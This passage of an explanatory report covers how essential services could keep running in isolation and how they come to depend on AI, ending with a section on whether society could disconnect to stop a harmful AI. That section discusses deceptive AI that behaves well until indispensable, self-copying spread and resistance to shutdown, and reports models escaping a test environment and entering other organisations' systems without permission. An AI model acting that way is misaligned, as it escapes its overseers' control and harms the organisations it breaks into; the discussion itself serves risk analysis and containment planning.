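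Recovery can also depend on outside systems and suppliers. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, advises operators to identify recovery procedures that need a licensing server or a connection to the office. The joint guide warns that operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, and suggests checking contracts for priority support. Such a contract helps in a local emergency, but a vendor that has promised priority to all its customers can't keep that promise if they all need help at once.

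### Controls that software can't override

An operator who suspects an intruder may be afraid to keep the plant running. Physical limits on the equipment can make it safe to continue, because no command can override them.

The United States passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019, partly in response to Ukraine restoring power by hand in 2015. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch promoted the act, and Congress attached it to that year's defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot in which national laboratories and volunteer companies would study ways to protect the grid's most important equipment, including analogue devices and controls that people work by hand. It did not require any utility to install such devices or controls, though it is sometimes described as bringing back analogue controls. It also ordered a national engineering strategy, which the Department of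 Energy published in 2022.

Much of the thinking about how to prepare essential services for isolation came from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. In 2007 its researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. The laboratory later developed a four-phase method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Engineers first choose the few outcomes that the organisation could not survive. Second, they map the equipment, people and suppliers involved. Third, they work out how a skilled attacker would cause each outcome. Finally, they change the system, preferably by physical means, so that the attack can't succeed.

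For example, suppose a waterworks normally adds two litres of a chemical an hour with a pump that can deliver 20 (these numbers are invented). An intruder could order ten times the right dose. If the works fits a pump that can deliver only three litres an hour, the worst overdose is one and a half times the right dose, whatever command the software sends. But the works can then no longer raise the dose sharply when a storm brings in dirty water, so an operator may need a second pump with a hand switch.

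This approach works best for a handful of dangerous outcomes, because redesigning everything an attacker could touch would be far too expensive. *A New Approach to OT Cybersecurity* points out that even small changes are slow, because engineers have to test each one for new faults before they trust it in a safety-critical plant. A smaller dosing pump only prevents harm, so it can't replace manual operation.

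### Drills

Crowell reports that CISA wants operators to practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation, through discussion exercises and drills. In a discussion exercise, managers talk through what they would do. This is cheap and can reveal missing phone numbers, but it won't reveal a seized valve.

Live drills are rarer. In November 2018 the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA brought utility crews to Plum Island, off the coast of New York, to restart a small, isolated grid from a complete blackout while another team attacked its controls. Few utilities could stage such a drill, and they don't need to. A waterworks can start by having one operator run one pump by hand for an hour while a colleague stands ready to switch it back to automatic. It can then try a whole shift, a night shift, and a shift without the most experienced operator.

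These drills should provide measurements as well as practice. The staffing example with 200 pumping stations relied on a guess of half an hour per visit, and a utility can replace that guess with its own figure by timing a crew's visits.

### Card payments without a connection

People also need to be able to buy food during an outage. Sweden is an important test case because so few people there carry cash. Its central bank, the Riksbank, has worked with banks, card companies and shops on card payments for food, medicine and fuel that would work during a communications failure of up to seven days. They set a target date of 1 July 2026.

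In a normal card payment, the terminal contacts the customer's bank, which checks the account and approves the payment. Offline, the terminal checks that the card is genuine and the card's chip checks the PIN. The terminal then stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. Nobody has checked that the customer has the money, so banks and card companies limit offline spending, and somebody has to bear the loss if a payment later fails.

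That loss may be small compared with closing the shop. If a hypothetical supermarket took 10,000 offline payments of 400 kronor each and 1% of them failed, it would lose 40,000 kronor on sales of 4 million. The failure rate could rise during a long outage as dishonest customers learn that nobody is checking balances.

Offline card payments still require electricity for the terminal and the till, and people who pay only by phone may not have a card with them. But the technology is old, and cardholders can use the same card they use every day. This comes close to the kind of fallback Geer argued for, one that stays in regular use, though the offline mode itself needs regular trials.

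### Stockpiles

Some countries hold national emergency stocks. Finland keeps enough grain in public reserves for at least six months of national consumption. Switzerland makes importers hold several months' worth of basic foods, fuel and medicines, and recovers the cost mainly through charges on those goods. Under the Swiss arrangement, companies keep selling the old stock and replacing it, so less spoils.

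Before a national grain reserve can feed people, somebody has to mill the grain, bake the bread and drive it to shops. Those steps need power, fuel and orders, so a stock is most useful during isolation when it is close to the people who need it and in a form they can use.

Waterworks can't simply stockpile three months of everything either. Many disinfect with sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach that loses strength in storage, and faster in hot weather. If it sat in a warm shed for three months, the works would need noticeably more of it to get the same effect. The works could store extra, keep the tank cool or make its own bleach, though it would then depend on supplies of salt and electricity. Diesel for generators also deteriorates, but more slowly. A waterworks isolated for three months would probably still need some deliveries, so it should arrange with its suppliers how to order and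 pay without a network.

### Who should pay

The agencies don't estimate the cost of these preparations, which would differ greatly between a village well and a national grid. In remarks quoted by ComplexDiscovery, Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said companies are often "not going to spend the money" on being able to disconnect smoothly, because it means keeping a lot of equipment on standby.

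He is probably right about companies acting alone. In the earlier invented example, a utility saved $1.6 million a year by dropping a fallback, while outsiders lost an average of $3.6 million a year. A yearly public payment between those two figures to keep the fallback would leave both the utility and everyone else better off.

The problem is worse for small places because they have fewer people to share the cost. If a separate log-in server, new switches and an engineer's time cost $200,000, that would be about $111 per person in Braham, which has 1,800 people, but less than a dollar per customer in Clayton County, which has nearly 300,000 customers. The larger system would need more equipment, but nowhere near 160 times as much.

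Customers could reasonably pay for protection that mostly benefits them, through a charge that the regulator approves. It is harder to justify charging a small town for the security of a military base that happens to use its water, so national taxpayers should probably cover that part. In March 2026, New York adopted cybersecurity requirements for water and wastewater systems and offered $2.5 million in grants to help smaller ones. At a hypothetical $100,000 per utility, that would cover 25 utilities.

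The investment also has benefits in peacetime. CISA says the same planning helps with natural disasters, communications failures and routine breakdowns, according to ExecutiveGov. This is plausible, since a plant that can run for a month without its phone company would have little trouble with a day-long outage like Rogers'. An operator that counts only the wartime benefit will therefore spend less than its own interests justify.

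### What is known about progress

Very little public evidence shows how many operators could isolate today. CISA had started its first pilot assessments by May 2026, but Andersen declined to name the operators. Most other figures come from companies that sell security products.

Only 13% of OT network segments, or sections of a network, are fully isolated, according to research by the security company Forescout reported in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026). Forescout also found that industrial and medical devices often share a segment with other company equipment, which makes an intruder harder to contain. But the figure describes networks in normal operation, while CI Fortify is about what operators can do in an emergency, so it doesn't show how many operators are ready. A plant with connected segments might have a well-practised plan to separate them, and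 a plant with fully isolated segments might stop within a week without a vendor's support.

Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) reports games consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on industrial, health care and commercial networks. The company analysed 45 million devices at 30,000 sites. If 50,000 of them were consumer devices, for example, that would be one device in 900, but an average of more than one per site. Claroty sells protection against such devices, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Even so, a site that doesn't know about a games console on its network probably hasn't finished step 4.

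CISA, the American agency that is supposed to check operators' progress, has been shrinking. Its regional offices, which are central to the CI Fortify assessments, had already lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations when the government approved 329 new hires in May, with the regional teams a high priority. But in September CISA ended six free assessments that regional staff had carried out for infrastructure operators, including its Cyber Resilience Reviews. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, attributes this to workload, while Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, connects the cutbacks to a smaller budget. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, reports that the agency was still recovering from the job cuts in late October, when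 it published a new strategic plan promising closer partnerships.

Dropping the old reviews may free some staff for CI Fortify. But CISA says its new assessments will focus on organisations that matter for defence, public health and the economy, so a small town's waterworks may now get neither a review nor an assessment.

### A convincing test

An assessor can check whether a written plan for isolation is sensible, but only a test can show whether the service would continue. A waterworks, for example, has to disconnect for a fixed time and measure the water it supplies.

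A water utility would set the pass mark for an isolation test beforehand, say 6 million litres a day, safe chlorine levels, and pressure that never falls below 20 pounds per square inch, a common American minimum. Somebody outside the operations team would choose the date, so that the team couldn't arrange for its best operator to be on shift. Staff would then cut every outside connection for 72 hours, including the vendor's log-in and the phone links to the wells. An outside observer would record the flow, pressure, water quality, hours worked, and every request to reconnect. Those requests may be the most useful result, because each one reveals a dependency missing from the utility's map.

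The works should test its vital systems by disconnecting them all at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that testing them one at a time can miss dependencies. For example, if the chlorine system gets the time from a server at the treatment plant, it will pass a test in which the plant stays connected.

Near the end of the exercise, the observer would pick a controller and declare it infected. Staff would have to rebuild it on a spare, using only the backups, tools and instructions on site. The time they took could then be used to calculate whether the engineers would finish rebuilding the essential controllers before the tanks ran dry.

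A three-day test can't prove that the works would last three months, but staff can check for some of the slower failures separately. They can set the clock forward by 90 days on a copy of the control system and see which certificates and licences expire. They can also calculate how long supplies will last. If the works used 90 litres of disinfectant during the test and has 900 left, the disinfectant will run out after another 30 days. Staff exhaustion is harder to predict, but if operators had to work 16-hour days to get through the test, the works probably couldn't last three months.

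The main argument against such tests is that they can cause the outage they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of whether the plant could power its cooling pumps in a blackout. Mistakes at a waterworks are far less dangerous, but its operators should still start with a one-hour test at a quiet time of year, warn the hospital, and agree in advance on the pressure at which they will stop the test and reconnect. They can extend the tests to a full shift and then to three days as staff fix the problems they find.

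Other services already accept the risk of regular testing. American hospitals run their emergency generators under load every month, and for four hours at least once every three years. US grid rules require the power stations that would restart the grid after a blackout to prove at least every three years that they can start without outside electricity. Some Spanish power stations with the same job could not start stably in 2025, so tests need to closely resemble real conditions.

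A waterworks eventually needs to test running in isolation at the same time as its neighbours, because during a solo test it can still get outside help. The chemical supplier's website still works, the phone company can send an engineer, and the next town can lend two operators. If the power company, the hospital and three nearby waterworks all disconnect on the same weekend, they will learn how many of them rely on the same fuel lorry.

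## How essential services come to depend on AI

During a test like that, a waterworks would also lose any AI system it reaches over the internet. Staff will hardly notice if the AI only drafts reports, but they may have to reconnect early if it recommends every chlorine dose and nobody on shift has set one without it for years. A waterworks in that position has AI dependence, meaning removing the AI system would seriously harm the service because no tested fallback exists.

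### Three ways to connect a service to AI

How badly a failure affects a service depends on where its AI runs and which systems the AI can use. A plant can run a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, on a computer on site, or send questions over the internet to a model in a provider's data centre. It can also use an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own in other organisations' systems. When chlorine runs low, for example, an agent might order more on the supplier's website, book a lorry and pay the invoice.

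| What goes wrong | Model on site | Model over the internet | Agent in other organisations' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's connection fails | Keeps working, unless it needs outside data or a licence check | Stops at once | May carry on where nobody at the plant can see it |
| The provider has an outage | Keeps working | Stops for many customers at once | Stops, possibly halfway through a task |
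| The provider withdraws the model | Keeps working, but gets no more corrections | Stops on the provider's date | Stops, and leaves log-ins and permissions for staff to cancel |
| The model misbehaves | Staff can switch it off, but other plants may have the same copy | Staff can stop using it, and the provider can correct it for everyone | Several organisations may have to block it and undo its work |

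An AI agent can keep working after its owner loses contact with it, because it usually runs in a data centre. If a waterworks loses its connection, its agent may go on ordering and paying. If the data centre fails, the agent may stop after booking a lorry but before paying the supplier. Staff then have to work out what it did from several companies' records.

Providers often withdraw AI models, usually to free up computers for newer models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice. That is enough time for an office that uses AI to draft letters. But an industrial controller may stay in service for 15 years or more, so a plant that built an online model into its control system would have to replace the model and retest it many times during the controller's life.

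### Where services use AI

Losing an AI system that gives advice is usually less serious than losing one that controls equipment directly. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with Australian, British and other partners, gives examples of both, though most are of systems that give advice. Close to the machinery, predictive models check sensor readings for early signs of a fault. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the office and may work on data exported from the plant. Some newer controllers run small models themselves, for jobs such as balancing loads.

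The agencies also work through a fictional case in which a company wants AI to predict a generator's failures 30 days ahead. If that system were unavailable for a week, engineers could go back to a fixed maintenance schedule and nobody would lose power.

Britain's electricity grid operator has used machine-learning forecasts of solar power in its control room, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of software that uses AI to read reports of equipment outages. People still run both grids. Water companies use similar models to detect leaks from sound or flow readings.

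In a 2024 government survey, 71% of American hospitals said they used predictive AI built into their electronic records, most often to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. Nurses can check on patients without these estimates, but a hospital that has planned its staffing around the estimates may have too few nurses to check on everyone.

By August 2025, AI from a company called Aurelian was answering the non-emergency lines of more than a dozen American emergency dispatch centres. It handles complaints about noise or parking and passes urgent calls to a person. Centres may easily manage without AI that only advises dispatchers. In a Danish trial published in 2021, a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests, but the alerts did not significantly increase how often dispatchers recognised them.

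AI more often controls equipment directly in logistics and transport. In 2025, Amazon introduced an AI model to coordinate the movements of its million warehouse robots. By December of that year, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles with no one at the wheel. Companies may have found it easier to hand over control here because a robot or a car can usually stop safely if something goes wrong, whereas a waterworks that stops can supply only the water left in its tanks.

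Programmers also use AI to write and repair the software that other services run on. Even a utility that doesn't use AI itself may wait longer for a security fix if its software supplier's programmers lose access to AI.

Surveys of companies tend to mix trials with routine work. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which almost a quarter of firms said they used AI agents "at least moderately". The survey covered only firms that already used AI, so the share among all waterworks and hospitals is probably lower. Only one in five firms had what Deloitte considered a mature way of governing agents.

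### How use becomes dependence

A company's first AI system usually works alongside people who could do the job without it. The company comes to depend on the system as it removes those people, takes on more work than they could have handled, or both.

Suppose a water company has 60 call-centre staff who each answer 50 calls a day, or 3,000 in all (the numbers here are invented). An AI assistant starts handling 80% of the calls. The remaining 600 need only 12 people, so the company keeps 15. Because nobody has to wait on hold, customers call more often, and the total rises to 5,000 a day. If the assistant then fails, the 15 staff can answer 750 calls, or 15% of the total. Even the original 60 could answer only 60%.

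The growth in volume may be the harder problem, because a company can rehire people it has laid off but can't easily persuade customers to call less. AI can also increase output much more than in this example. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American defence official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and some of the difference came from restrictions on the government's own AI tools. But a team that really worked 12 times faster, and took on 12 times as much work, could not go back to its old methods without dropping most of that work.

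An AI that was meant only to advise can also end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. An operator who has accepted a model's recommended dose 500 times in a row may stop checking the recommendations. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation.

Companies that use the same AI provider also can't lend each other staff when the provider fails, because they all run short at the same time.

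### The "AI resilience gap"

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that companies and regulators mostly ask whether an AI system is trustworthy, for example whether it is accurate, fair and well documented. Shelby says they should also ask whether the service would continue without the system. A bank could have a model that meets every rule on trustworthiness and still be unable to process payments when the model's provider has an outage.

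Shelby's July 2026 paper on British finance cites a 2024 survey in which around three quarters of financial firms used AI. Most of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

The proposed method has five steps. A firm first lists every AI system that each important service relies on, including those hidden inside products it has bought. It then sorts these systems into four tiers by how much the service needs them and what could replace them.

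| Tier | How much the service needs the AI | Possible replacement | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A great deal | None | Tell the board, plan how to leave the provider, and try to create a replacement |
| 2 | A great deal | Another model, or a slower method without AI | Practise using the replacement |
| 3 | Little | None | Make sure the AI does not spread into critical work |
| 4 | Little | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

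The third step is to decide how wrong the AI can be before the firm treats it as failed. Firms usually set a limit on how long a service may be down, but a failing model often keeps producing output. In Shelby's example, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets credit starts serving a new kind of customer. More and more of the model's decisions are wrong, but it still scores every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no fault and staff don't know to start the fallback.

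Step four is to maintain a fallback, which Shelby considers the most neglected part. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby argues that a documented fallback without the resources to run it "is not a control". It needs staff who know how to work without the AI and practise often enough to keep that skill. Otherwise the AI belongs in tier 1, however the firm has classified it. The water company's assistant started in tier 2 because 60 people could do its job. It moved towards tier 1 as the company cut those staff, even though the software stayed the same.

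The last step is to add up everything that relies on one provider. A firm might use the same company's models for customer service, reading documents and office work. Losing all of these on the same day could be critical even if no single one is.

Shelby's argument about fallbacks is convincing, and the American dispatchers who had never used their agency's card system are a good example. But the paper's examples are invented, and it does not measure how many firms have AI in tier 1. The tiers also depend on each firm's own judgement, so a manager who wants to avoid trouble can put almost anything in tier 2. A firm could reduce this problem by accepting only fallbacks that have worked in a drill within, say, the past year.

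British financial firms must already show that they can keep important services within set limits during a severe disruption, which gives them a reason to do this work. A small American water utility may have no comparable duty. The guidance from CISA and its partners is closer to the utility's needs but is voluntary.

### Guidance for industrial plants

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Like Shelby, they want operators to set a threshold below which the plant stops using the AI. They suggest checking the AI against separate sensors and people's own senses. For example, an operator might hear grinding from a pump that the AI has classified as healthy.

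Plants can fall back on ordinary automation, which a bank's call centre can't do. The agencies ask for mechanisms that return any process run by AI to traditional automation or manual operation. Google has used this arrangement to cool its data centres since 2018. An AI system in the cloud proposes new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checks them against limits before applying them. If the AI fails or an operator switches it off, the local system goes back to its ordinary rules. Nobody has to turn valves by hand, and the main effect is that Google uses somewhat more electricity.

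The guidance also covers a dependency that a plant might take on unknowingly, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors whether the product can run on the premises without a constant connection, and to negotiate the right to switch the AI features off, which is much easier before the purchase than after it.

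The agencies put more emphasis than Shelby does on keeping the AI from doing damage, and less on how many people the plant would need without it. They rightly say that human involvement keeps operators in practice, but approving a recommendation on a screen is poor preparation for running the plant without the AI.

### When an AI provider fails

On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT, and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, returned errors for more than ten hours. At the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI traced the errors to a routine update that cut many of its servers off from the network. For most users this was a nuisance, because they could wait or switch to another company's chatbot. The outage is weak evidence of what would happen if a hospital or power grid relied on the model for urgent work.

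On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a fault that lasted several hours. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude were still working, but many people could open neither service, so switching from one to the other did not help them. A hospital whose staff used one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

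A large outage could also overwhelm the remaining providers. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all AI requests, and each can take on a fifth more than its usual load. If the largest fails, the other two could handle an extra 6% and 4% of all requests. That 10% is only a fifth of the failed company's requests. A backup contract is therefore much more useful if it reserves capacity than if it only provides a log-in.

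### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

The cars' software runs on board and treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation of its choice from a person at a remote centre. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and resumed it a day later.

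A queue like this can grow very quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins then has to wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though requests are arriving only 50% faster than staff can answer them.

In this case the AI's fallback was people, and Waymo did not have enough of them. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the company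 handles each car's request separately.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If a stopped car can't reach the remote centre, somebody may have to come and move it. Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they need to contact the centre less often. This should help when traffic lights go dark, but it may not help in a different event that leaves every car needing assistance at once, such as an earthquake.

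The harm came from Waymo's cars blocking the streets. San Francisco did not depend on them, since people could still walk, drive or take other transport. If robotaxis had replaced most of the city's taxis and buses, passengers would also have been stranded.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

In early 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, partly through Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

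In late February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the six months also covered some use by civilian agencies. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out, which suggests the government expected to need its help.

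In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. The process was slow because, according to Scientific American, staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified information. One expert told the magazine that it takes "months and months and months" to install even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon.

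The Pentagon's removal of Claude was originally due to finish by the end of August, but it ran late. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report. The removal took a little over seven months.

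Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court throughout. In August, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). A customer planning how to replace a model may therefore not know for months whether it will have to replace it.

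Michael said the change had "been great", and that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

Seven months is fast for replacing software in classified military systems. But Claude kept working while the Pentagon installed its replacements, so the case only shows how long an orderly replacement takes. If Anthropic's models had suddenly become unavailable in February, the Pentagon could have needed several weeks to recover some systems and several months to recover others. Until then, its analysts would have had to work without AI during a war.

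### Chinese models and the "years" it would take to remove them

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. The committees examined three companies that use them: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

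The committees say that replacing products derived from AI models "can take months of work", which is close to the Pentagon's experience. News coverage, such as *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), took them to be warning that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees' foreword uses those terms to describe how foreign technology has spread in the past. Its main example is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

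Finding the models may take longer than replacing them. The committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Huawei equipment is easier to find because it is installed on phone masts at known addresses. A utility may not know that software it bought from an American supplier contains a Chinese model, so it would have to ask the supplier, who might have to ask another supplier. Shelby's first step, listing every AI system a service relies on, would make the search much easier if companies did it when they bought the software.

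Essential services benefit from being able to download a model and run it offline. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but it could not switch off copies already running in American plants. The committees also found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. A utility that wants capable AI may therefore have to choose between depending on an American company's data centre and trusting a Chinese model on its own premises.

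### Is AI easier to replace than older software?

Language models are probably easier to replace than earlier software. A program usually sends a model instructions in plain English and gets text back, so programmers can often use another company's model with only small changes to the instructions. By contrast, replacing a plant's supervisory control system can mean rewriting the logic for hundreds of pumps and valves. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a company's programs and the model, so that the company can change provider in one place.

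The new model still has to be good at the job. Scientific American points out that each model makes characteristic mistakes, which users learn to watch for. Analysts who knew Claude's usual mistakes had to learn those of its replacement. An agent is probably harder to replace than a model that answers questions, because it also has accounts, permissions and unfinished tasks in other organisations' systems.

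Being able to switch AI providers easily protects a service if one provider fails, but not if the service loses its internet connection, because the replacement is usually online too. A company that can switch between three models in an hour may feel safe enough to let go of the last staff who can do the work manually. In a long disconnection, it would then be worse off than a company that kept those staff because it never trusted its provider.

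AI could also make an isolated plant easier to run. An inexperienced operator could use a model on a laptop, with the plant's manuals and drawings stored on it, to find out which valve to open next and why. The young operator who kept a town's water running after a lightning strike relied on written procedures. With a model, an operator could also get answers to questions the procedures did not cover. This would be most useful at small utilities, which have few experienced staff and often can't spare one to answer the phone.

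An on-site model could also speed up repairs. The waterworks in the earlier example needed 180 hours of engineers' work to rebuild 60 controllers, which took four people nearly four days. If a model could halve the time for each controller by preparing and checking the files, they would finish in less than two days. The halving is a guess, but a drill could measure the actual time saved.

The plant would have to prepare for this while it is still connected. The model needs a computer that will run on backup power, current copies of the drawings, and protection from intruders, since planners are supposed to assume one is already inside. The model can also make things up, as CISA and its partners warn, and an invented valve number could flood a building. Operators should check its instructions against the gauges and the printed drawings.

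A plant that relies on such a model for its recovery would still depend on AI, but the AI would run on a laptop instead of in a data centre. That is still an improvement, because staff can keep a spare laptop. They should also run the isolation test once with both laptops switched off.

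## Whether society could disconnect to stop a harmful AI

If an AI system runs on two laptops at a waterworks, staff can stop it by switching off both. An AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers in many countries would be much harder to stop, and people might have to cut large parts of the internet to do it. The worry is that they wouldn't, because too much else would stop as well. The argument has four steps:

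1. A harmful AI might spread beyond its maker's data centres.
2. Stopping it might then require wide disconnection.
3. Wide disconnection would disable essential services.
4. People would therefore delay it or refuse to do it.

Past outages are evidence for the third step, but the other three are mostly forecasts.

### Dependence as an obstacle to unplugging

Researchers who study how to keep AI under control were making this argument by 2023. They pointed out at least six ways a system can become hard to unplug. It can gain power too fast for people to react, or without anyone noticing. It can have backups in many places, defend itself, or spread by copying itself. People can also come to depend on it, and then they may not want to unplug it even if they could.

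Society can come to depend on an AI that is neither clever nor hostile. Once a company has sold a useful AI product to hospitals and power grids, everyone who would lose something in a shutdown has a reason to oppose one. The same researchers worried about a deceptive AI that behaves well until so many people use it that switching it off would be extremely disruptive. Some of them recommended keeping AI out of critical infrastructure for this reason. Essential services still use AI mostly for advice, so many of them could still follow that recommendation.

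MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues in its essay *Takeover Not Required* that unplugging AI would do more harm with each generation of the technology. Its example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. The hospital managed without AI a year earlier, but removing it now would mean 100 more deaths a week.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, makes a more cautious version of this argument. It accepts that switching off a dangerous system often works, but this requires people to notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without causing something worse. An organisation might have the legal right and physical access to switch off an AI but no workable way to operate without it.

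Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this outcome is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, staff who still have the old skills and practised handovers all make switching off less disruptive. They also point out that a second way of running a hospital makes it easier to stop a dangerous AI, but a second copy of the AI makes it harder. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't estimate how likely any of this is.

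### Spreading beyond the data centre

By late 2026, AI models could break into other organisations' networks without a person directing them. Small Wars Journal reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. If so, the companies' arrangements for containing AI shared a weakness, because one startup's mistake could affect all three.

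An AI that breaks into a company has not necessarily copied itself there. To survive its maker's attempt to shut it down, it would have to move its model, a very large file, onto computers powerful enough to run it and keep using them without the owners noticing. Open-weight models don't need to escape, since copies already exist around the world, and the maker could not recall them if the model turned out to be dangerous.

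How far an AI has spread matters as much as how capable it is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses both to sort AI systems that resist human control:

| | Not yet widespread | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | A nuisance that poses no serious containment problem | A swarm of simple copies on cloud servers and home devices, which are hard to remove because there are so many |
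| High ability | An AI that has just escaped and still relies on computers people can identify | An AI embedded in infrastructure that has prepared for attempts to stop it |

Only the cases in the right-hand column are likely to require wide disconnection. A capable AI that has just escaped could quickly become one of them, so there may be little time to stop it by narrower means. For example, an AI that starts with one copy and doubles the number every day has eight copies after three days, so a company that notices then has eight computers to find. The AI has about 1,000 copies after ten days and more than a million after 20.

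### Cutting the power to data centres

One objection to the second step is that a program running in a building can be stopped without switching off the internet. The largest AI models run on specialised chips, mostly in big data centres whose owners and addresses are known. Cutting the power to one of these data centres stops every model running there without disconnecting the rest of the network.

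Shutting down one region's data centres would still do some damage, because many of them also run software for banks, hospitals and shops. A fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia in 2025 caused trouble as far away as Britain. But losing one region's data centres for a day would be a far smaller problem than losing the internet.

Less disruptive measures are also available for accidents in which no AI is working against people. For example, many AI agents might react to one another faster than anybody could follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too quickly. The breakers trip automatically, give people time to look at the problem, and are easy to reset.

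Switching off data centres would not be enough if some copies of the AI were on home computers, or in countries whose governments didn't believe in the danger or saw an advantage in letting it continue. Gruetzemacher thinks that an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many more than two or three, so the necessary response could jump from shutting down one building to shutting down a large part of the network. The AI may also have started something that continues without it, such as malware that stays on other people's computers after the AI's own are switched off.

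Authority is another problem. According to MIRI's essay, it is not at all clear what would happen if the US president ordered every AI company to shut down tomorrow.

A partial shutdown may only delay a harmful AI. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, the number doubles every day, and the authorities switch off 90% of them. The remaining 100 copies grow back to 1,000 in a little over three days. If the authorities also disrupt the networks and slow the doubling to once every ten days, the recovery takes about 33 days. A month could be very useful, but only to people who know how to find the remaining copies.

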